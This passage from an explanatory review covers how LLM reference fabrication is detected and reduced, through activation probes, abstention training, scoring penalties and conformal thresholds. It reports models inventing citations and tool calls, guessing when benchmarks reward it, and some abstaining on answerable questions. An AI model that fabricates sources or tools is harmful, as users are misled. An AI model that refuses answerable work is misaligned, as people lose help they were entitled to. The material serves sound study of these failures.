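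The team instructed Claude to be sceptical of "highly specific or obscure claims" and to choose "insufficient information" when in doubt, and then counted that label as hallucinated. Real but obscure works could therefore have been labelled as invented, and a probe trained on those labels would learn to flag obscurity. Relabelling 224 answers with the stronger Claude Opus 4 raised the AUCs by only about 0.01, which suggests that random labelling errors had little effect. But two Claude models given the same instructions may well mislabel the same works.

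### Probes trained on citations

Two studies from 2026 trained probes on references alone. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used 4,587 citations that the open model Tülu 3 8B produced when answering questions about American case law, scientific papers and medicine. About half of the citations were fabricated.

Naboulsi first tested a general truth probe trained on true and false statements about science and common misconceptions. It separated true from false statements of that kind with an AUC of 0.947, but its AUC on citations was 0.434, no better than that of probes trained on shuffled labels. A probe trained on citations reached 0.886 on citations from new questions. A general truth probe may therefore be useless for citations, even in the same model.

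The citation probe might have been detecting hard questions instead of false citations. To test this, Naboulsi estimated difficulty from how often a related base model gave any citation for each question. A probe trained to predict this estimate separated real from fabricated citations with an AUC of only 0.522. Even among questions about obscure works and questions with no correct citation, the citation probe scored 0.895.

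This is good evidence against one simple explanation, but the difficulty measure was crude, with only five levels, and didn't account for how rare each cited work is. A third of the questions had no correct citation, so the probe may have scored higher partly by recognising such questions. The new questions came from the same three fields as the training questions, so the result doesn't show whether a probe trained on case law would work on medicine. The labels are noisy here too. Naboulsi labelled 150 citations and agreed with the automatic judge on 78% of those it had marked as fabricated. Naboulsi had planned to use the 70B version of the model but lacked the computing power.

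*Where Fake Citations Are Made* trained a separate probe for each part of a reference in Qwen2.5 32B. The test topics differed from the training topics, though all were in computer science. The probes had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on the parts they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other parts, which is close to guessing. A probe trained to detect wrong authors is therefore almost useless for checking titles. The invented textbook has two real authors, so a checker would need the title probe to catch it, and perhaps also one trained on whole references.

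The best layer also differed by field. The signal was strongest at layer 46 of 64 for wrong authors, at the last layer for wrong titles, and near the first layer for wrong years, where it then faded. The researchers tested these probes on finished references that they had fed back into the model with a tag around each field, so the results don't show that a probe could stop the model from writing a false title.

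The same study looked for individual neurons, the units inside each layer, whose activity correlated with errors. It selected between 30 and 224 per citation field from about 1.8 million. Multiplying the activity of the title neurons by four cut the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 4.7%. Switching them off raised it to 82.8%, whereas switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it to 59.9%. This suggests that the neurons help cause the errors. But each condition covered only about 100 references, so the gain from switching them off amounts to six or seven titles. For journals and conferences, switching neurons off made the results worse.

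These narrow probes failed outside their own task, while Obeso's probe, trained on names, dates and references together, also worked on mathematics. Training on a wide range of examples may make a probe transfer, but nobody has tested this directly by adding one kind of example at a time to a citation probe.

### Features for known and unknown names

Probes can work without anyone knowing what pattern they rely on. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a likely candidate for such a pattern in Gemma 2, a family of small Google models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a few components, called features, from a very large set. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise.

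The team asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest. Across all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, the feature for known names was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and the feature for unknown names was active on the invented titles "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men".

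In these examples, changing a single word was enough to switch the features, which is encouraging for detecting titles assembled from real ones. But the invented textbook's title contains the whole real title with words added, which may be harder to detect.

The features also affect behaviour. When the team strengthened the unknown-name feature, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it answered a question it had previously declined, inventing facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

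A similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, explains how a familiar name can lead to a false attribution. In a chat, features that favour declining to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. When asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, who is famous for his work on deep learning, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real paper that Karpathy didn't write.

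Several features for known names were weakly active on Karpathy's name. Suppressing them made the model decline to answer, so they seem to have contributed to the false answer. The model represented Karpathy as a known name but had no reliable link from him to a paper. This is one case, and this kind of tracing captures only part of what a model computes. Still, a detector that relied on these features would tend to miss false references attributed to famous authors, such as Hillier and Lieberman in operations research.

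### Familiar falsehoods

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that this is a general weakness because activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model can recall this association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but also to say wrongly that he was born there.

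To test the idea, the researchers had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual sentences and sorted the errors by how much each depended on the person or thing named in the sentence. They blocked the model's access to that name and measured how much its predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

| | Number | AUC of detectors |
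|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 0.48 to 0.69 |

Existing detectors separated unassociated errors from correct answers well but did little better than chance on many associated errors. This is partly because errors were sorted as associated if they resembled correct recall in one respect. But associated errors also behaved like correct answers in tests on parts of the computation that the sorting didn't use.

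A good overall score can hide poor detection of associated errors. If a detector has an AUC of 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.60 on associated ones, its AUC over all the errors in the table is 0.85. The associated share of errors rose with the subject's popularity, from about 1% for the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects to 29% for the most-viewed.

Nobody has sorted invented references this way, but the textbook looks like an associated error because GPT-4 always gave it the real book's authors. If it is one, a probe would tend to miss it for much the same reason that repeated questioning does, and running both checks would help less than you would expect from their separate scores.

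If the same argument holds, the probe will also raise false alarms on real but obscure works, which a model recalls only weakly. Obeso's labels may make this worse. In Naboulsi's results, however, the citation probe did slightly better on obscure and unanswerable questions than overall, which is evidence against this prediction. A direct test would measure the probe only on invented references paired with real ones that are equally rare in the training text.

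### Probes that predict semantic entropy

Getting labels takes the most work in building an ordinary probe. *Semantic Entropy Probes*, mentioned earlier as a way to reduce the computation that repeated sampling needs, avoids labels by predicting how much a model's answers would vary.

The training procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to each question and compute their semantic entropy.
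2. Choose a threshold and label each question "high" or "low".
3. Record the activations from a single answer.
4. Train a linear probe to predict the label from those activations.

After training, the probe needs only one answer, and nobody has to know which answers were right. *ShED-HD* (2025) notes that this avoids repeated sampling when the detector is in use, though the training questions still require it. *Semantic Entropy Probes* found that the prediction works even from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. A system could therefore decide to search for a reference instead of producing one from memory.

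Probes trained on right and wrong answers did better than the entropy probes on tasks like those in the training data, but worse on new tasks. This fits with Naboulsi's finding that a probe for one kind of truth may not work for another, whereas uncertainty may look more alike across tasks.

A probe that predicts entropy misses the same fabrications that entropy itself misses. Even a perfect probe would predict low entropy for the invented textbook. Obeso and colleagues also describe these probes as somewhat less accurate than the sampling they replace.

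### Why a detector needs labelled errors

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why training a detector on true statements alone usually fails, even though library catalogues could supply millions of real titles to train on.

In its framework, a "language" is a set of statements that could be the true ones. The detector has a collection of these sets but no indication of which one is correct, and it must learn from examples whether a model's output stays inside the correct set. If all the examples are true statements, detection is typically impossible. If the examples also include false statements labelled as false, detection is possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

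For example, suppose one candidate set contains only the textbooks in a catalogue, and another contains those textbooks plus a copy of each title with "and Decision Making" added. Every real title the detector sees belongs to both sets, so more real titles will never rule out the larger one. A detector that rejects everything it hasn't seen would reject real books too. A single invented title from the larger set, labelled "false", rules that set out.

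The result supports the expensive labelling that Obeso and colleagues did, but it doesn't show how many false examples a detector needs, or what happens when some labels are wrong, as they are in all of these probe studies.

Some detection methods don't use labels. Semantic entropy probes rely instead on how much the model's answers vary. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) has the model check a statement and uses the activations from that check, on the view that they predict hallucination more reliably than the activations of the statement itself. Both methods depend on the model's own knowledge, so they can miss a falsehood that the model has learned firmly.

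### Access and retraining

A probe needs the model's activations, which ordinary users of a commercial chatbot can't access. The developer could run a probe and show its scores, or a checker could feed the chatbot's answer through an open model and probe that model's activations instead. The transfer results from Obeso et al. make the second option plausible, but the largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024. A current commercial model has probably learned about many real works that the open model hasn't, and the probe might flag those as fabricated. Running the answer through a second model also takes more time and computing power than probing the original model.

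Even a developer with full access has to keep checking a probe, because its weights fit the activations of one version of one model and further training changes those activations. The change may be modest. Ferrando and colleagues found features in the base version of Gemma 2 that still controlled refusals in the chat version, after a good deal of further training. But this doesn't show that a probe's threshold would still give the same rate of false alarms. A developer should therefore test the probe on freshly labelled references after each update and retrain it if the rate has changed.

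## Training models to abstain

Most of the checks described so far detect fabrications after a model has written them. A developer can also train the model to abstain, which means saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. This only works if abstaining scores higher than a wrong answer, which isn't the case on most tests.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Even a tiny chance of being right gives guessing the higher average score, so the best strategy is to answer every question.

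Kalai and colleagues use facts that occur only once to explain why a base model generates falsehoods. To explain why further training doesn't remove them, they compare models with students who bluff in exams. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by scores on tests that reward guessing. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give it less credit than a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

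*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of this work, compares two OpenAI models on the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
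| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini above GPT-5-mini in the ordinary test, although o4-mini made nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini's abstentions seem to have been mostly sensible. When instructed to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions but got only another 5.8% right, so about one in eleven of the extra answers was correct.

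### A penalty that sets the threshold

The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Choose a threshold t, the lowest chance of being right at which the model should answer. Then give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its average score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So answering beats abstaining only when p is greater than t.

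With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A guess with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. A guess with an 80% chance scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5 and 9 for t = 0.9. The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds, and the journal version has 3.

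Exams for people have penalized wrong answers for decades, including earlier versions of the SAT. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. Without a stated penalty, a model can't adjust to the test, so it loses points if it is too cautious for a lenient test or too bold for a strict one. With a stated penalty, the same model can guess what an acronym stands for when the penalty is small and decline to give a lift's load limit when the penalty is large.

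They tried this on four models from 2025, with and without a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the score without the check, then the score with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no scoring rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
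| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check prevented errors for every model. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it each time, but it improved every score that included the penalty.

The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but they still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. Stating the threshold is therefore not enough by itself. In ordinary use, people rarely state one, so a model also has to estimate how much an error would matter.

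### Refusals as examples and as rewards

The older way to teach abstention is to fine-tune a model on examples of it. R-Tuning, the best-known version, identifies questions beyond the model's knowledge and trains the model to express uncertainty about them. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used their own version as a baseline. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, and if none matched the answer key, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know".

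Under this rule, a question that the model gets right once in 256 attempts counts as known, so the model learns to answer it, although it would learn to abstain under almost any sensible threshold.

TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The model generates several responses to a question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If there are two responses, one wrong and one abstaining, the average is −0.5, so training favours abstaining. If the reward were −1 for everything except a right answer, the two responses would score the same and the model would learn nothing from them.

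TruthRL in this form doesn't need a separate estimate of what the model knows, because the sampled answers provide one. If a group has one right answer, two wrong ones and one abstention, the average reward is −0.25 and abstaining becomes more likely. With two right answers, one wrong one and one abstention, the average is +0.25 and abstaining becomes less likely. The rule therefore favours abstaining when fewer than half of the attempted answers are right.

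The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, answered without retrieved documents. The abstention rate is the share of questions left after subtracting right and wrong answers.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 46% |
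| Qwen2.5 7B, two-outcome reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-outcome reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

The two-outcome reward did what the argument about exams predicts. It gave the highest accuracy and all but eliminated abstention.

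R-Tuning made Llama abstain on nearly half of the questions, but its remaining answers were no more reliable than before. Llama must therefore have refused questions it would have answered correctly at about the same rate as questions it would have answered incorrectly. With TruthRL, Llama abstained about as often, but 60% of its remaining answers were right.

Wei and colleagues score each model by subtracting its percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of right ones, so a model that never answers scores zero. Models trained with TruthRL scored above zero on average, but Qwen scored −1.6 on NQ, a set of questions from Google searches, and −1.7 on MuSiQue, a set of hard questions on which only 3.6% of its responses were correct. Llama scored −7.7 on MuSiQue. The paper's headline result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from a test in which the model also received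 retrieved documents, so it is weak evidence about answers from memory.

### Movable thresholds and total refusal

A threshold of 50% is too low for references, since few people would accept a bibliography in which half the entries might be invented. One way to raise it is to reward the model for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the rewards of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but adds an adjustable reward, r, for abstaining. If p is the probability that an answer is right, its expected reward is 2p − 1, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is above (1 + r)/2. Setting r to 0.5 gives a threshold of 75%.

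*TIAR* (2026) bases the reward for abstaining on the model's estimated chance of answering each question correctly. The estimate is the share of correct answers among the sampled attempts, excluding abstentions. If exactly half of those answers are correct, the reward for abstaining is zero, as in TruthRL. But estimates from a few samples are rough. A model with a 60% chance of answering correctly will get fewer than half of eight attempts right about 17% of the time.

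A harder problem is that training can make a model abstain too often. According to *KARL* (2026), fixed three-outcome rewards often drive a model to abstain on every question. All its responses then earn the same reward, so none differs from the group's average and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents this kind of collapse as a caveat to the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues recommend, because training may never reach a scoring rule's best strategy, even when that strategy is the right one. The paper's fix requires more weight on correctness than on calibration, and is otherwise close to the method of Damani and colleagues, which rewards correct answers and well-calibrated confidence together.

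Training can also get stuck at the other extreme, where the model always answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which is the score derived above multiplied by 1 − t. If all the sampled responses are answers, raising the threshold t from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers every reward by 0.2. Each reward's difference from the average stays the same, so the stricter threshold has no effect. A model can learn when to abstain only from questions that it sometimes answers and sometimes doesn't.

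### A second model that chooses which answers to show

Terven and colleagues compared this kind of training with leaving the answering model unchanged and training a selector to decide which answers users see. Both approaches started from Qwen3 14B, an open model, and had to work at thresholds of 65% and 85%.

The selector is a copy of the model with a small add-on, trained to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer is right. Its training data consisted of four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, with all 8,000 marked right or wrong against the answer key. Its predictions were then calibrated on another 500 questions. The system shows an answer only if the predicted chance that it is right exceeds a threshold, and otherwise replies that it doesn't know.

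The table averages results across the two thresholds. "P(True) filter" uses the original model's judgement of its answer, calibrated on the same 500 questions. The reinforcement learning row shows the variant that did best on the trivia test.

| Test and method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, threshold in the prompt only | 45.3% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| TriviaQA, reinforcement learning | 21.5% | 6.1% | 72.4% |
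| TriviaQA, P(True) filter | 15.6% | 4.6% | 79.8% |
| TriviaQA, selector | 26.4% | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| NQ, threshold in the prompt only | 14.8% | 42.3% | 42.9% |
| NQ, reinforcement learning | 5.2% | 4.9% | 90.0% |
| NQ, P(True) filter | 3.9% | 6.8% | 89.3% |
| NQ, selector | 5.4% | 4.1% | 90.5% |

On TriviaQA, the selector let through many more right answers than the filter did, with about the same number of wrong ones. Much of this gain came at the 85% threshold, where the filter let through only two of 2,000 answers. The selector's three training runs took less than two hours in total, compared with nearly 24 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs.

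The reinforcement learning results are inconclusive. The team tried four variants of the reward and training schedule, but the results differed so much between repeated runs that no variant was reliably better than another. These runs used only 504 questions, a quarter as many as the selector had, so they don't show that the approach fails.

Neither approach worked well on NQ, which the team used only for testing. Every answer the selector showed had an estimated chance of at least 65% of being right, but only 57% were right. Under the team's scoring, a program that never answered would have scored higher.

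Part of this failure may come from the grading software, which marked an answer wrong unless it matched the answer key almost exactly. A person reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found 40 that the software had wrongly marked as errors. Correcting just those 40 raised the selector's average score on NQ from −0.012 to −0.004, and the margin of error then included zero. So the selector may do no harm on NQ, but it hasn't been shown to help there.

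NQ and TriviaQA both consist of short general-knowledge questions, so moving from one to the other is a small change of subject. The change would be much larger for a model trained to abstain on trivia and then asked for papers on structural engineering.

Every question in these tests has a right answer, whether or not the model knows it. Terven and colleagues note that AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, also includes questions that are unanswerable because they lack information or rest on a false premise. For example, the question "Who wrote *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*?" has a false premise because the book does not exist. Training on answerable trivia gives a model no direct practice in rejecting such questions.

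### Reasoning and invented tools

The reinforcement learning that developers now use heavily to improve reasoning may undo some of what abstention training achieves. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested this with 296 requests that each require a particular tool, such as one that gives the current time in a named village. In one version the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both cases was to admit that it couldn't help. A language model judged whether the tested model had instead invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

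| Qwen2.5 7B | No tool available | Irrelevant tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100% |

In the failures in the first column, the model fabricates content without calling a tool. For example, it might make up a function for looking up the time and the time it supposedly returned. The rate also rose when the team trained the model only on school mathematics, which involves no tools. General damage to the model's ability to follow instructions probably doesn't explain the rise, since its score on a standard test of that ability fell only from 62.4 to 59.8.

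Yin and colleagues called the relationship causal in the 2025 version of *The Reasoning Trap*, but their 2026 abstract says only that better reasoning is "associated" with more invented tools. The more cautious wording is justified because the two kinds of tool training differed in more than reasoning. They used the same data and settings, but the version with reasoning learned the task far better, reaching a reward of 0.45 against 0.28. Some of the difference in invented tools may therefore come from how much the training changed the model rather than from reasoning itself.

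The effect was also much smaller in newer models. Qwen3 32B invented tools in 5.1% of the no-tool cases with its reasoning mode off and 8.8% with it on. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini both reason before answering, but in the SimpleQA comparison GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and o4-mini on 2.6%. So reasoning doesn't prevent a model from abstaining. A more likely problem is training that rewards a model for completing a task but not for saying that the task is impossible.

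Yin and colleagues found that prompt instructions only slightly reduced the number of tools the model invented. Training on pairs of better and worse responses reduced it substantially, but also made the model considerably worse at its tasks.

### Questions the model could have answered

Any system that abstains will withhold some right answers. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Qwen gave 57% fewer right answers after R-Tuning than before. With TruthRL, Llama's accuracy fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%, but that drop understates the loss because the training also improved the model's answers. Training with the two-outcome reward raised Llama's accuracy to 36.7%. Compared with that reward, TruthRL led to 16% fewer right answers for Llama and 35% fewer for Qwen.

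The biomedical audit by Topaz and colleagues suggests that abstention can also greatly reduce how often a model gives real references. Claude Opus 4.8 declined so often that it named real papers in at most 37.7% of its responses, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 did so in at least 77.6%. If Opus 4.8 could recall the literature about as well as Opus 4.6, it must have declined many requests that it could have met, although declining may have been the best response to passages with no obvious real paper to cite.

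Whether this is too cautious depends on the threshold. At t = 0.75, one invented reference cancels out three real ones. A doctor looking for evidence about a drug might set a much higher threshold, while a student who plans to look up every title might prefer a model that guesses.

### One doubtful reference in a long answer

A model that is asked for ten references and is unsure of one should leave that one out and say that it can offer only nine, rather than refuse the whole request. The TruthRL and selector results above come from questions with a single short answer, where the model can only answer or abstain, so they don't show whether a model trained this way would omit one doubtful item from a list.

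There are reasons to doubt it. Suppose a model could list ten references, nine with a 95% chance of being real and one with a 40% chance. Kalai and colleagues fit long answers into their framework by counting an answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they add that it would be natural to consider how many errors it contains. The choice matters a great deal. If the chances are independent:

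- Scoring the whole list as one answer gives it a 25% chance of being right, or 63% without the doubtful reference. Both are below a threshold of 75%, so the model should refuse to give either list. A single reference would have a 95% chance of being right and earn the same point as a perfect list of ten, so this scoring favours very short lists.
- Scoring each reference separately with a penalty of 3 gives the nine good ones an average of 0.8 points each, or 7.2 in total. The doubtful one would lose 1.4 points. The best response is to list the nine and omit the tenth.

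A single reward for the whole answer also applies equally to its correct and incorrect parts. If a list of ten references scores −1 because one is invented, training makes the nine real ones less likely too. Rewards for individual claims, like those in *Think Through Uncertainty*, avoid this but require checking every claim in every training answer.

Some methods don't allow partial abstention. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), the model can abstain at any point while writing, but doing so ends the whole response and hands the request to a fallback. This saves computation when the reasoning is hopeless, but in a bibliography it would omit every reference after the doubtful one.

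Probe results suggest that abstention learned on short questions might partly transfer to long answers. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on trivia still worked on long answers, but less well, so the two settings share much of the signal but not all of it. A model that has learned to act on this signal in one setting may still not act on it in another. A direct test would request the same bibliographies before and after abstention training and separately count the invented and real references that disappeared. Counting only the invented ones would make a model that gives shorter lists look better than it is.

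### The fabrications that remain

Training a model to abstain reduces the number of fabrications but doesn't mark those that remain. If the model gives nine references, they all appear in the same format, and nothing in the list shows which of them, if any, are invented.

When a model often abstains, the references it does supply may be no safer than those from a model that rarely abstains. In the biomedical audit, Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated a larger share of the references it supplied than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never declined.

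The fabrications that remain after abstention training may also be harder to detect. A model that abstains when it is unsure produces fewer of the inventions that repeated questions, stated confidence and probes are best at finding, and those it still produces will tend to be consistent and highly confident. Abstention training has one advantage over repeated questioning, because its labels come from an answer key. If the training questions included one about the invented operations research textbook, naming Hillier and Lieberman would count as an error no matter how consistently the model did it. But that would correct the model on only one title. To abstain on the next title assembled from familiar parts, the model would need some internal sign that the title is new, and for inventions of this kind that sign may be weak or absent. Searching a library catalogue doesn't depend on such a sign,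 so abstention training shouldn't make the remaining fabrications harder to find that way.

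## Setting thresholds and combining checks

Most of these checks produce a score, and someone has to decide whether software should respond by passing the claim, showing it with a warning, withholding it or looking it up. The best choice depends on how likely the claim is to be invented and how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

Suppose looking up a reference costs 1 unit of effort, showing an invented one costs 20, and withholding a real one costs 4. If a reference has a probability q of being invented, passing it costs 20q on average and withholding it costs 4(1 − q). Looking it up always costs 1, assuming the lookup gives the right answer. The cheapest choice is then:

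- pass the reference if q is below 5%
- look it up if q is between 5% and 75%
- withhold it if q is above 75%.

If no database covers the claim, withholding it is better than passing it once q exceeds about 17%. A warning keeps the claim visible, but it only helps if readers act on it.

### From a flag to a probability

A flag doesn't give q by itself. The checker also needs the base rate, which is the share of invented items among those it checks. The calculation is easiest with odds:

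odds after a flag = odds before × (share of inventions flagged / share of real items flagged)

The detector in the first section catches 80% of invented references and wrongly flags 10% of real ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a reference is invented by 8. If 20% of references are invented, a flag raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:1, which gives a precision of 67%, as before. If 2% are invented, the odds rise from 1:49 to 8:49, and the precision is 14%, also as before. When the detector doesn't flag a reference, the odds are multiplied by 0.2/0.9. The chance that an unflagged reference is invented is then 5.3% if 20% of all references are invented, and 0.45% if 2% are.

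With the 5% threshold above, this detector is more useful at a base rate of 2% than at 20%, even though its precision is lower. At 20%, even an unflagged reference has a slightly more than 5% chance of being fabricated, so the checker should look up every reference and the detector saves no work. At 2%, the checker can pass the 89% of references that the detector doesn't flag and look up the rest, which takes about seven lookups for each fabricated reference found. That is a precision of 14%, which is acceptable when flagged references are looked up but would be far too low if they were deleted automatically.

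### Risk, coverage and random abstention

Coverage is the share of items that a system shows, and risk is the share of those shown items that are wrong. Agrawal and colleagues call risk the false discovery rate, and their plot of risk and coverage is a risk-coverage curve.

For the list of 100 references with 20 inventions, showing every reference gives a coverage of 100% and a risk of 20%. Withholding the 24 flagged references gives a coverage of 76% and a risk of 5.3%. Withholding 24 references at random would give the same coverage, but the risk would stay at about 20%. A perfect detector would reach zero risk at a coverage of 80%. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) plots this curve with accuracy in place of risk, for the answers that look least suspicious.

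The comparison with random abstention is important because another common measure, wrong answers as a share of all questions, makes any system that abstains look good. Abstentions don't count as wrong under this measure, so refusing half the questions at random cuts the error rate in half.

### A monitor that did worse than chance

Bhaskar Gurram tested a monitor against this baseline in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*. The monitor reads an agent's trace and makes the agent abstain when a second tool request fails or when the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. It uses no language model and takes about 7 microseconds per trace.

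In an initial test on 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the method abstained on about a third, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Abstaining at random at the same rate would have lowered it to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing the right tasks. These figures also relied on the crude word-matching test that had given Gemini-2.0-Flash far too high a score.

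Gurram then rescored the 475 tasks that the validator could check. The monitor had abstained on 186 of them. In a separate run without the monitor, GPT-4o-mini got 100 of those 186 wrong, whereas 186 tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 wrong answers.

| | No monitor | Monitor | Random abstention (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered | 475 | 289 | 289 |
| Right | 144 | 41 | 88 |
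| Wrong | 331 | 248 | 201 |
| Risk | 69.7% | 85.8% | 69.7% |

The share of all 475 tasks that received a wrong answer still fell, from 69.7% to 52.2%, but the answers given were less likely to be right than before.

The rule about numbers wrongly flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures. By the crude labels, only 24% of its 62 abstentions were on wrong answers, although 56% of all answers were wrong. The rule about failed requests did better, with 85% of its 139 abstentions on wrong answers by the same labels, but it depended on a fault in the test software, which hadn't given the model the names of the tools' parameters. When the software supplied them, most of the failed requests disappeared and the rule applied to only 2.7% of traces.

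The monitor also missed tool calls with the wrong city or patient, which run normally and trigger neither rule. It may have done worse than chance because it could not detect answers given without any tool call. GPT-4o-mini often answered without running a tool, and the validator counts such answers as wrong when the task requires one. The monitor could abstain only in sessions where the agent had at least tried to use a tool, and the answers in those sessions were probably right more often.

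Gurram attributes part of the shortfall to variation between runs, since two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini disagreed on about 15% of labels. This noise would make a good monitor look closer to random, but it doesn't easily explain a result 30 below random.

### Thresholds with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold with a guarantee for new answers. Trying several thresholds on old answers and choosing one gives no such guarantee. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies the method to answers that contain several claims. Let α be the error rate that the user will accept, such as 20%.

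1. Collect n questions, called the calibration set, and have the model answer them.
2. Split each answer into claims, give each claim a confidence score, and have people label it true or false.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true. This is just above the score of its most confident false claim.
4. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest and take number k, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
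5. For a new question, remove every claim that scores below this threshold and join the rest into an answer.

With 50 calibration questions and α = 20%, k is 40.8 rounded up, so the system uses the 41st threshold. The new question also has a lowest safe threshold, which nobody knows. If the question resembles the other 50, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined order, so it has a 41/51 chance, or 80.4%, of being no higher than the 41st calibration threshold. With n calibration questions, the chance that the filtered answer has no false claims is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 calibration questions.

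The guarantee holds whatever the quality of the scores, but a bad score will remove many true claims. The best practical score in the experiments came from having GPT-4 write five more answers and counting how many of them contained the claim. The researchers checked the claims in GPT-4's answers to 50 questions of each kind by hand. The approximate results were:

| Task | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims removed |
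|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | Half |
| Google search questions | 75% | 90% | A quarter |
| Maths problems | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

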